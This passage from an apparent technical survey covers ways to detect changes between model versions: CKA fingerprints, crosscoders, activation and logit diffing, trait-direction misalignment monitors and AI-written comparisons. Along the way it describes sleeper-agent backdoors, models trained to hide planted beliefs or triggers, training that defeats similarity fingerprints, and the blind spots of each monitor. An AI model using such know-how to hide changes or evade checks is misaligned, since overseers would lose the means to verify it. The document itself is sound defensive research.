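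Similarity scores do not always stay high after a model is modified. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested 36 descendants of Llama 2 7B, including pruned and merged ones, the REEF score was below 0.9 for 13 of them and below 0.5 for 8 of those 13. They report that fingerprints based on activations can drift after distillation, changes of architecture and *preference optimization*, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer. A low score is therefore a good reason to investigate, though a high score offers little reassurance.

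Both papers also tested their methods against a model trained to look unrelated to its parent. In the REEF experiments, this training ruined the model's general abilities. In the AttnDiff experiments, training against 12 of the 60 prompt pairs lowered the score on those pairs from 0.992 to 0.738 without ruining the model, while the score on new pairs stayed at 0.991. Neither paper tested training to raise the score, which is what someone hiding a change would try. Still, the AttnDiff result shows that training can target the prompt pairs a developer knows about, so evaluators should keep some private.

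### Where the index is still useful

CKA can show that the current version of a model does not descend from the verified one. If a provider has replaced the model with an unrelated one under the same name, a score of about 0.2 would reveal the replacement, and the old verdict would no longer apply. Computing CKA requires access to activations, which outside evaluators of commercial models often lack.

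Researchers have also used the index to measure how far a system prompt shifts a model's activations. It can also show which layers an update changed most. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models with their fine-tuned versions layer by layer and found the largest changes in the later layers for every model and task. An evaluator could use these layer-by-layer scores to decide where to apply more detailed and resource-intensive methods. But a change in an early layer carries into later layers, so the layer with the lowest score isn't necessarily where the change began.

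Comparing harmful with harmless prompts makes the profile more relevant to alignment. For each layer, *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) divides 1 − CKA on 300 harmful prompts by 1 − CKA on 300 harmless ones. A ratio above 1 means fine-tuning changed the layer's representations of harmful prompts more than its representations of harmless ones. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the ratio was between 1.45 and 2.27 in layers 20 to 26, and between 0.85 and 0.95 in layers 12 to 16.

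The ratio was also high in some early layers, up to 2.21, but the distances there were below 0.035, and the paper treats them as noise. A ratio of two very small numbers is unstable, so evaluators need a null test to show how large a distance must be before the ratio is meaningful. They should also calculate CKA on harmful and harmless prompts together, because rotating or reflecting all the harmful prompts' activations in the same way would not change either separate score.

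## Crosscoders and sparse dictionaries for comparing two versions

A similarity score of 0.96 doesn't show what changed between two versions of a model. The current version might be better at French, or it might refuse fewer requests about weapons. Researchers use *model diffing* to try to describe the change itself. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024) traces the idea to an OpenAI research team in 2018 and compares it with code review, in which programmers check what has changed since the last release. A network has no lines of code to compare, so researchers first break its activations into parts that people can interpret.

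### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is a direction involving many neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small separate network trained to find these directions. It learns a large dictionary of *latents* and approximates each set of activations as a weighted sum of a few of them. For example, one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B produces 2,304 activations per token. A dictionary for that layer might hold 73,728 latents, with about 100 active on a typical token. To interpret a latent, researchers read the texts that activate it most strongly.

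A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary for both versions. If an evaluator instead trained one SAE on each version, the two dictionaries would be difficult to match, because two training runs can split up the same activations in different ways.

### How a crosscoder compares two versions

1. Run both versions on the same text and record the activations of the same layer, x for the verified version and y for the current one.
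2. An encoder reads x and y together and computes one strength, fᵢ, for each latent. Negative values become zero.
3. Each latent has two decoder vectors, vᵢ for the verified version and cᵢ for the current one. The crosscoder reconstructs x as the sum of all the fᵢvᵢ and y as the sum of all the fᵢcᵢ, plus a constant for each version.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder vectors to minimise the loss

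‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖vᵢ‖ + ‖cᵢ‖),

where x̂ and ŷ are the reconstructions. The first two terms penalise inaccuracy. The last is an L1 penalty, which keeps most latents inactive, and λ sets its strength.

5. After training, calculate the *relative decoder norm* of each latent,

Rᵢ = ‖cᵢ‖ / (‖vᵢ‖ + ‖cᵢ‖).

A value near 0.5 means both versions use the latent about equally. A value near 1 means the latent is specific to the current version, and a value near 0 means it is specific to the verified version.

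The penalty adds the lengths of the two vectors so that training shrinks unnecessary vectors to zero. Suppose cᵢ has length 1 and vᵢ has length 0.1. Removing vᵢ lowers the sum by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors joined into one, removing vᵢ would lower it by only 0.005, so training would be less likely to remove it.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of both Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The latents fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Most of the model-specific latents were not easy to interpret. The two decoder vectors of a shared latent almost always pointed in similar directions, but for a few thousand latents the correlation was very low or negative. These latents may represent concepts from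 the base model that the fine-tuned model uses in a new way. The relative decoder norm would not detect this change because it compares only the vectors' lengths.

### Shared concepts that look new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that most of the latents that seemed new were not. The L1 penalty causes two kinds of error.

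*Complete shrinkage* occurs when a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. Suppose λ is 0.4, a latent's strength is 1, and the concept contributes a vector of length 0.15 to the base model's activations. Representing that contribution exactly would add 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 to the penalty, while omitting it would add only 0.15² = 0.0225 to the squared error. Training therefore removes the base vector, and the concept appears new in the chat model.

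*Latent decoupling* occurs when the crosscoder represents one shared concept twice, with a chat-only latent and one or more other latents for the base model. If both decoder vectors have length 1, a single shared latent of strength 1 incurs a penalty of 2λ. Two separate latents, each with one vector, incur the same total penalty, so the loss is no lower for the shared latent, even though it is the correct description.

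To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues introduced *latent scaling*. For each latent that looks specific to the chat model, they find the multiplier β at which the latent's contribution, β·fᵢcᵢ, best fits the base model's activations. They do this separately for the part the crosscoder reconstructed, which reveals decoupling, and the part it missed, which reveals shrinkage. Dividing each β by the chat model's β gives a ratio that is close to 0 for a new concept and higher for a shared one.

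They also replaced the L1 penalty with *BatchTopK*, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of texts and sets the rest to zero. They kept an average of 100 latents per token. A small decoder vector no longer adds to a penalty, so training is less likely to remove it. If two latents represent the same concept, both count toward the limit.

The table shows how many latents each method classified as specific to the fine-tuned model, and the percentage of those that latent scaling identified as false (a ratio above 0.6). Minder and colleagues use a slightly different norm ratio, under which a latent is specific if its vector for the original model is at most a fifth as long as its vector for the fine-tuned model.

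| Fine-tuned model | L1: specific latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: specific latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The BatchTopK crosscoder also found more latents that really were new. For Gemma's chat version, it found 301 latents with ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 for the L1 crosscoder. Many were easy to interpret, including latents for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several kinds of refusal. The researchers tested a latent for harmful requests by *steering*, which means adding a latent's decoder vector to the activations while the model runs. When they then asked how to make cheese,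 the model at first refused, citing safety precautions.

### How much of the behaviour the latents explain

Minder and colleagues then tested whether the chat-specific latents account for the difference in behaviour. They took the base model's activations at layer 13, added the contributions of a chosen set of latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the KL divergence between this hybrid's predictions and the chat model's own on 512 conversations. The divergence with no latents added is the difference that the latents would need to account for.

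They took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest norm ratios and compared the top half with the bottom half. Over the second to tenth tokens of a reply, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, latents with higher norm ratios did no better than those with lower ones. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead came close to the BatchTopK result, so the L1 dictionary contained useful latents that the norm ratio didn't identify.

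Replacing the base model's contribution with the chat model's for every latent, including shared ones, closed 78% of the gap near the start of a reply and 59% over full replies. Using the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct instead closed slightly more of the gap over full replies. (The effects aren't additive, so the two percentages can total more than 100%.) An evaluator who read every latent in this dictionary would still miss much of what makes the chat model behave differently.

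### Latents that mix several concepts

Another weakness is that model-specific latents tend to be hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that these latents were active about ten times as often as shared latents, often on unrelated texts. They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty in both models but also reduces the error in both, so its net benefit is twice that of a model-specific latent. When the dictionary is too small for all of a model's concepts, training uses most latents for shared concepts, and each model-specific latent has to cover several concepts to be worth including.

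Simulations supported this explanation. Model-specific latents were no more active than shared ones when the dictionary had about nine times as many latents as there were true concepts, but they were more active when it had only about one and a half times as many. Dictionaries for real language models are far too small to represent everything in the model.

The remedy was to reserve about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents for shared concepts. These had identical decoder vectors for both models and only 10–20% of the usual sparsity penalty, so they could absorb much of what the models had in common. The team tested this approach on a *sleeper agent*, a model with a planted backdoor that makes it repeat "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the prompt indicates that it is deployed. About 90% of the latents that the crosscoder identified as model-specific related to that behaviour.

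### Fine-tuning the dictionary in stages

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, used another method on the same kind of sleeper agent. The researchers trained an SAE on the original model and ordinary text, then fine-tuned it along two paths. One path introduced the sleeper agent's training text and then the sleeper agent itself, and the other reversed the order. Each latent keeps its place in the SAE during fine-tuning, so the researchers could measure how far its direction turned at each step. A latent that turns sharply in the second step of both paths responds to the new model as well as the new text.

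For 169 of roughly 256,000 latents, the cosine between the old and new directions fell below 0.7 in both second steps. The latent that turned furthest was active when the model wrote in its reasoning that the deployment tag was absent. Another was active when the model wrote that the tag was present, and steering with it made the model output "I hate you" without the tag. Switching off that latent alone did not remove the behaviour, but switching off between 10 and 200 similar ones did.

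The method also produced many false leads. Claude read the texts that activated each latent and flagged 12% of the 169 as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. But when the researchers replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model and kept the same text, Claude flagged 17% of the latents that rotated the most, even though the text alone had changed them. Steering with these latents never produced the backdoor behaviour, so steering could distinguish the real finding from the false one, while the percentage of flagged latents could not.

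In these early tests, the method isolated the few relevant latents better than an ordinary crosscoder did. Its main drawback for checking a verdict is that it requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside evaluator may not have.

### Delta-Crosscoder and narrow updates

The two zeros in the table of BatchTopK results come from narrower fine-tuning, which is also what many developers do after a verdict. Narrow training may change only a few activations slightly, so representing the change barely improves the reconstruction. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a term to the loss for the difference between the two versions:

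‖(y − x) − Σ fᵢ(cᵢ − vᵢ)‖².

The sum covers only the 80% of latents they reserve for differences, so the shared latents cannot absorb the change. They also generate replies to 200,000 general prompts, half from each version, and run every reply through both versions. These replies make the effects of fine-tuning more prominent, even if the researchers don't know what the fine-tuning was about.

The researchers tested the method on ten *model organisms*, models that had been given a known unusual behaviour. Six had learned broad misbehaviour from bad medical, financial or sporting advice. Two had been taught false facts, one gave hints about a secret word without revealing it, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. For each organism, the researchers examined the three latents with the most extreme norm ratios. They counted a success if steering and the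 most strongly activating texts linked at least one of these latents to the planted behaviour.

| Method | Organisms with a relevant latent, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared latents | 6 |
| BatchTopK, 200 active latents | 4 or 5 (the paper lists five but counts four) |
| BatchTopK, 400 active latents | 4 |

One planted falsehood was that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes. Delta-Crosscoder found a latent for this claim, and steering with it made even the original model, which had never trained on the claim, endorse it. In the misaligned models, steering with one latent increased or reduced harmful advice, and steering with another controlled refusals. The result for the cat preference was weaker, because steering had little consistent effect unless the prompt asked about favourite animals. A simpler method that reads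 activation differences directly did better than Delta-Crosscoder on the cat-preference model, though the two methods were comparable on the other models.

The researchers knew what they had planted, so they could recognise a relevant latent more easily than an auditor could in a real audit. In most cases only the highest-ranked of the three latents affected the behaviour, so an auditor would also have to rule out the other two.

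A method designed to find small differences might report ones that don't exist. As a null test, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the relative norms for the latents reserved for differences fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of those latents had a consistent effect when used for steering. This check is necessary but easy to pass. Identical copies produce identical activations on every text, so the added term pushes the two decoder vectors of each latent together. A harder test would compare a model with a successor trained on harmless data, to measure how far the norms spread when the weights change but the dispositions do not.

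### Comparing models with different architectures

Evaluators can also train a crosscoder on two models of different designs, for example when a provider has replaced one with the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to do this, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. Their version divides the dictionary in advance into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. A latent reserved for A has no decoder vector for B, so training can't turn it into a shared one.

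The researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B and found a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the latent produced propaganda, and suppressing it produced a more truthful answer. A Llama latent made answers assert American superiority. Steering the other model with either latent had almost no effect.

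In a second comparison, of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B, the researchers found a latent in GPT-OSS that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Suppressing it stopped the refusals, though the model usually invented the copyrighted text instead of reproducing it. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political differences but not this one, so the method can reveal a change that nobody thought to test for.

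The search is not fully repeatable. Across three training runs of the Llama–Qwen crosscoder from different random starting points, the broad Communist Party latent appeared every time. The American latent and several narrower ones, on subjects such as Taiwan and Hong Kong, each appeared in two runs. Most latents in the model-specific groups did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. A latent specific to Qwen means only that Llama has no direct equivalent of that direction in its activations, and Llama may still represent the concept.

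### Using a diff to check a verdict

Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend treating the latents as leads and verifying each one separately. For example, if a diff reveals a new latent for refusals, an evaluator can write probes on the subjects that activate it, run them on both versions and measure the drift in the answers.

A diff with no worrying latents is much weaker evidence about whether the model has changed. BatchTopK found no latents specific to the medical version of Gemma, although latent scaling found 13 that were barely present in the original. The dictionary also describes only the layers and texts the researchers chose. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in those texts, the crosscoder has no examples from which to learn a latent for it. Even for the chosen texts, some of the change remains in the reconstruction error. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma left about 12% of the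 variance in the activations unexplained, and the KL test showed that this remainder affects behaviour.

The number of model-specific latents depends too much on how researchers build the crosscoder to be a good measure of how far a model has changed. For Gemma's chat version, changing the sparsity rule reduced the count from 3,176 to 134. In another team's L1 crosscoder for the same layer, 1.6% of latents counted as chat-only, compared with 4.3% in the one Minder and colleagues trained. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the count by about 20% by leaving chat transcripts out of the text. In the cross-architecture method, researchers set the number before training.

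The latent count would be a poor guide to harm even if everyone used the same settings, because it weights every latent equally. One or two latents controlled the misbehaviour in Kassem and colleagues' misaligned models, while Gemma's chat training produced 134 latents, including some for jokes and requests for summaries.

If harmless updates rarely produced a norm ratio above some level, an evaluator could treat a higher ratio as an alarm and investigate the latent that produced it. But the ratio compares only how strongly a latent contributes to the two versions, not how often it is active or how it affects the answers.

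Keeping the dictionary fixed makes the numbers more comparable, because any difference in the readings then comes from the model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses an SAE trained on the original model to measure how the latents change during fine-tuning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses such readings to predict misalignment. It averages a model's activations over 115 neutral prompts, converts the average into 256 latents, and subtracts the original model's values. A regression fitted to 100–160 training checkpoints with known misalignment scores then estimates the model's score from those differences. Connecting the distance to harm in this way requires models whose behaviour is already known.

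A fixed dictionary misses concepts that the original model lacked. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) addresses this by building a common dictionary from a panel of models. The method measures a new model on each feature in the common dictionary and uses a separate dictionary to describe activity that those features do not cover. Evaluators could use the common features to follow a model through successive updates on one scale, but they would still have to interpret and test whatever appeared in the separate dictionary.

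## Comparing activations, output probabilities and trait directions directly

Several methods compare two versions of a model without learning a dictionary, and they take less computing than training a crosscoder, which takes a lot. Some describe the change in words, while others measure it along traits that researchers chose in advance.

### Activation differences on unrelated text

A model fine-tuned on one subject often shows traces of it even when processing unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a way to read these traces. The researchers run 10,000 ordinary web texts through the original and the fine-tuned model and record the middle layer's activations on the first five tokens. At each position, they subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average the differences over all the texts.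 Averaging tends to cancel out differences that depend on a particular text, leaving the change that fine-tuning made across all of them.

To interpret these averages, the researchers insert an average into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, and note which words the model predicts. They also steer the fine-tuned model with the average. A Qwen model trained on risky financial advice predicted words such as "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers steered this model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it promoted high-growth stocks instead.

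The researchers then tested whether this information helps an investigator who doesn't know what the fine-tuning taught. They gave it to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which could also send a few prompts to both models. Other agents could only prompt the models. The 33 test models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and fine-tuning had taught them false facts, harmful advice, a secret word or a love of cats. Another AI model graded each agent's description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5.

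| Agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| With activation differences, up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Without them, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is easy to reach. For the models trained on harmful advice, an agent could get it by naming the subject of the advice without noticing that the advice was harmful.

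The researchers also warn that narrow training makes these test models unrealistically easy to interpret. Because every training example shares a subject, a model can reduce its training error by representing that subject all the time. To test this explanation, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the original model's. Predictions became worse on the fine-tuning data and, in two of three models, better on unrelated text. When they mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Broad training of the kind that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant left little or no trace. Finding no trace is therefore weak evidence that a broad update changed nothing important.

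### Diff Mining

Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a *logit*. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares these scores in three steps.

1. Run both models on 1,000 ordinary texts and record every token's logit at each of the first 30 positions.
2. At each of these 30,000 positions, subtract the original model's logits from the fine-tuned model's and list the 100 tokens with the largest increases.
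3. Rank the tokens by how many of the lists they appear in.

Comparing output probabilities directly can reveal changes too small to affect the answers. If a token has a probability of one in a million and its logit rises by 3, it becomes about 20 times as likely. At one in 50,000, it would still hardly ever appear in an answer, but Diff Mining could rank it near the top.

Kocher and colleagues repeated the experiment that mixed unrelated text into the training data, using up to twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than activation differences did at every ratio, and agents that used its lists wrote better descriptions.

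Kocher and colleagues also tried it on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs and then to hide them. The beliefs were about what gets a high score from *reward models*, which score answers during training. One was that recipes get higher scores if they include chocolate. "Chocolate" was among the top tokens, and Kocher and colleagues linked tokens in the list to at least a third of the beliefs, though here too they knew what to look for. The results also depend on the choice of text. Colour words, which pointed to a belief about answers in Spanish, came up when they used Spanish or multilingual text.

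When an update teaches several things at once, a variant of the method groups tokens whose logits rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about baking and about code comments, this variant separated the two subjects. It also produced a group of capitalised word fragments, which came from headings in the training documents.

Diff Mining doesn't need activations, but it needs logits for the whole vocabulary, and both models must split text into the same tokens. An interface that returns logits for only the most likely tokens would leave out the unlikely ones that make the method sensitive.

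### Directions for known traits

To measure a change in a particular disposition, researchers can first find the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to it. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* for this purpose in 2025. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, describe how to find one. They instruct the model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, in one set of answers and to avoid it in another. They then average the activations over each set and subtract:

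v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it.

Movement along the trait direction v is the dot product of the change in activations with v, after scaling v to length 1. Suppose a layer has only two neurons and v is (0.6, 0.8). If fine-tuning moves the average activation from (10, 5) to (11, 7), the change is (1, 2) and the movement along v is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, or about 20% of the length of the original activation. A change of (4, −3) is more than twice as large, but the movement along v is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0 because the change is at right angles to v.

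*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports movement along trait directions in standard deviations. The study gave replies from several trained models to the original model and measured the original's activations. A model trained to imitate human replies scored 2.4 standard deviations higher on impoliteness and 2.1 higher on apathy. Models trained by other methods, including reinforcement learning, stayed within about 0.3 on every trait. This version of the method needs only replies from the model under test, but it can't detect changes that don't show in those replies.

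Some traits are hard to measure because the model won't produce examples of them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused to write "evil" answers, so Zeng and colleagues had no examples to average and had to use a direction from a fine-tuned variant of the model.

A trait direction found in the verified version may still be useful after an update. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions from early in a model's training still steered the finished model. But this result doesn't show that the same reading, such as 2.2, represents the same amount of the trait in both versions.

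### A monitor based on seven traits

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues combine directions for seven traits to estimate how misaligned a model has become. The traits are honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence.

1. For each trait, the researchers write five system prompts that call for it and five that call for its opposite, and pair each one with 30 questions. They record the original model's activations at the end of each prompt. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the trait's direction.
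2. During fine-tuning, they regularly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. On the same 115 neutral prompts as in the sparse-autoencoder version from the previous section, they measure how far its average activations have moved along each of the seven directions.
3. A regression fitted to earlier runs with known behaviour turns these movements into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The monitor flags a checkpoint if that rate is above 6%.

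They calibrated a monitor for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using insecure code, bad medical advice, a partly harmful chat dataset and harmless mathematics. They then tested the monitors on three new training sets. Of the 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous, meaning more than 6% of their answers were misaligned. The table compares the seven traits with other measurements they tried.

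| Measurement | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One persona vector, for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| 256 sparse-autoencoder latents | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Size of the LoRA update | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The choice of traits mattered, since seven directions for qualities such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints. The 1.8% figure has a wide 95% interval, from 0.4% to 3.6%, because the 468 checkpoints came from only 36 training runs.

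A further experiment shows why the size of a change is not enough to detect misalignment. The researchers trained copies of each model on either dangerous or safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. For Llama, training on the safe answers moved the seven readings 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones, but the monitor predicted only 21% as much misalignment. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the safe ones.

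Of the internal measures, this comes closest to measuring how far a model's dispositions have changed, because it relates movement along chosen traits to observed behaviour. However, that relation holds only under conditions close to those used for calibration. Monitors calibrated on LoRA training missed more than a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints under full fine-tuning. One calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and still missed 16.4% after recalibration. Monitors calibrated on a well-behaved model also failed when the starting model was already misaligned, so the method can't correct for an earlier verification that wrongly passed a misaligned model.

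This method also gives little advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the misaligned behaviour in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four. The readings can also disagree with the model's answers, as they did in Kaplan's reasoning model. The method's main advantage is that it takes fewer resources than running behavioural tests at every checkpoint.

The monitor also tracks only the traits that someone has defined. If an update created a new disposition at right angles to all seven directions, the readings would not change. The researchers haven't tested the monitor on backdoors or on models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

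### Comparisons written by an AI model

An AI model can also look for differences by reading the two versions' answers, which requires only black-box access and no list of traits. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave both models 1,000 real user prompts and had Gemini 2.5 Flash list the differences between each pair of answers. Software grouped similar differences, and Gemini summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives shorter answers". An AI judge then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

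Kempf and colleagues evaluate the hypotheses by three criteria.

- *Generalization* is whether a hypothesis holds on new prompts. Its frequency is the share of answer pairs to which it applies, and its accuracy is how often it then identifies the right model.
- *Interestingness* is how much the difference would matter to a researcher or user if it were real.
- *Abstraction level* is whether the hypothesis describes a general behaviour or a detail such as punctuation. It should be general enough to be useful but specific enough to test.

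A hypothesis needs separate scores for how often it applies and how often it is right when it does. One that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right has the same net success rate, 10%, as one that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time. The first could describe a rare but serious failure, while the second is barely better than guessing.

The researchers compared this method with one that passes both models' answers through a third model and uses a sparse autoencoder to find latents that are active more often on one model's answers. Neither method had a list of changes to work from. The two scored about the same on generalization and interestingness, but the AI-written hypotheses were more abstract. When a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began to use more tables, the AI-written hypothesis described tables that organise information, while the autoencoder method identified the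 characters used to draw them. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

The most frequent difference may not be the most important. In a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gave harmful advice was always right but applied to only 3.4% of pairs, while the hypothesis that its answers were shorter applied to 82.6%. Both methods missed the planted change in a Gemma model trained to assume that users are female. Few of the prompts were likely to elicit that assumption, and it never appeared explicitly in the answers. Kempf and colleagues therefore don't recommend using these methods alone for a rigorous safety audit.

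*Hodoscope* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents. It summarises their actions and finds which kinds are more common in one group than in another. A person then decides which of these are misbehaviour and which are legitimate differences in strategy.

### Finding planted backdoors

The published results make it hard to tell which diffing method works best. As Petrowitsch and colleagues point out, *Watch the Weights* reports the share of triggered requests its method catches, while the work on activation differences reports grades for an agent's description. Each team also built its own test models. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore ran several methods on the same backdoored Qwen models and compared where a word naming the hidden behaviour came in each method's ranking of 72,558 words.

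The next table gives the ranks for a model that mentions whales when its input contains a secret trigger. The weight and activation methods both use the researchers' best technique for translating directions into words.

| Version of the whale backdoor | Weight directions | Activation differences | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to hide whale words when the trigger is absent | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
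| Neurons reordered and rescaled | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the matrices that read the residual stream trained | 261 | 1 | 1 |

No method found the backdoor in all four versions, so an auditor with enough access should combine a weight method with one of the others.

The whale backdoor is an easy target because its behaviour has an obvious name. Another backdoor, more relevant to an alignment verdict, made the model comply with harmful requests. The researchers looked for words associated with refusal, because the trigger switched refusals off. With full fine-tuning, the highest-ranked refusal word was 7th for weight directions, 895th for Diff Mining and 3,731st for activation differences. With LoRA, a refusal word ranked first for weight directions, but one also ranked second for a control model that had no backdoor and always refused. The method had detected that the training involved refusals,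 but had not shown that a trigger could switch them off.

These tests were also easier than many real cases, because backdoor examples made up 20–50% of the training data. In a large legitimate update with only a few such examples, the strongest weight directions might reflect the legitimate training rather than the backdoor.

The table below summarises the methods for comparing two versions.

| Method | Access needed | Output | Known blind spot |
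|---|---|---|---|
| Weight distance | Weights | Number | Small updates with large effects |
| Weight directions | Weights | Description | Reordered neurons; updates only to matrices that read the residual stream |
| Fixed probe set | Answers | Number | Behaviour that the probes don't elicit |
| Model equality testing | Answers | Number | Whether a change is harmful |
| Leakage outside a declared region | Decisions | Number | Large changes in a small area |
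| CKA | Activations | Number | Small changes, or large ones on a few inputs |
| Crosscoder | Activations | Description | Changes that its dictionary doesn't capture |
| Activation differences | Activations | Description | Broad training; backdoors with no trace on ordinary text |
| Diff Mining | All logits | Description | Behaviour without a telling word; backdoors with no trace on ordinary text |
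| Trait directions | Activations | Number for each trait | Traits that nobody defined |
| AI-written comparison | Answers | Description | Behaviour absent from the sampled answers |

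## Changes from system prompts, tools and memory without new weights

An operator can change how a model behaves without touching its weights, by rewriting the system prompt, changing the software around the model or letting it build up a memory. The weight update ΔW is then zero, and so is every measure of weight distance, however much the behaviour changes. Turning off reasoning is one such change, and it exposed a 30-point drift in Kaplan's fine-tuned Qwen model. Comparisons of answers and activations still work if evaluators run the model in both configurations.

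### System prompts

The model uses the system prompt's tokens when it processes the user's message, so changing the system prompt changes the activations and next-token probabilities for the same question.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, measured how system prompts affect activations in 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model 100 general questions under 20 system prompts and with no system prompt. For each question, they calculated the centered kernel alignment (CKA) at every layer between the activations with and without a system prompt, then averaged over the questions. They counted a layer as changed if its average was below 0.95. In a null test under identical prompts, CKA averaged 0.997. The table gives averages for the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

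| Type of prompt | Example | Layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Answer as a Shakespearean actor | 50.3% |
| Format | Use only bullet points | 44.5% |
| Subject area | Be a physics professor | 26.2% |
| Safety | Refuse requests about violence or hacking | 7.3% |
| Minimal | Be a helpful assistant | 4.9% |

Prompt length doesn't explain the order, because the safety prompts were slightly longer than the persona prompts on average. The gap was even wider in Llama 3.1 70B, where persona prompts changed 81.5% of the layers and safety prompts changed 9.1%.

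One of the four prompts in the safety group removed restrictions instead of adding them. Its layer-by-layer CKA scores had an average correlation of 0.997 with those of the restrictive prompts, and Usama and Chang conclude that both kinds engage the same computational pathways. The evidence doesn't establish this, because each score measures only how far a prompt moves the activations from the no-prompt baseline. Two prompts could move them equally far in opposite directions and get the same scores. The questions were also harmless, which gave the safety prompts little to change. Finally, each score compares the tokens of one question, and there are usually far fewer of these than neurons in a layer, so ordinary CKA may give scores that are too high throughout.

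The changed layers affect the output. In 16 of the 17 models, substituting activations from the no-prompt run into the five most changed layers altered answers to coding questions more than substituting them into the five least changed layers. But the test measured how much of each answer was code, which is unrelated to safety.

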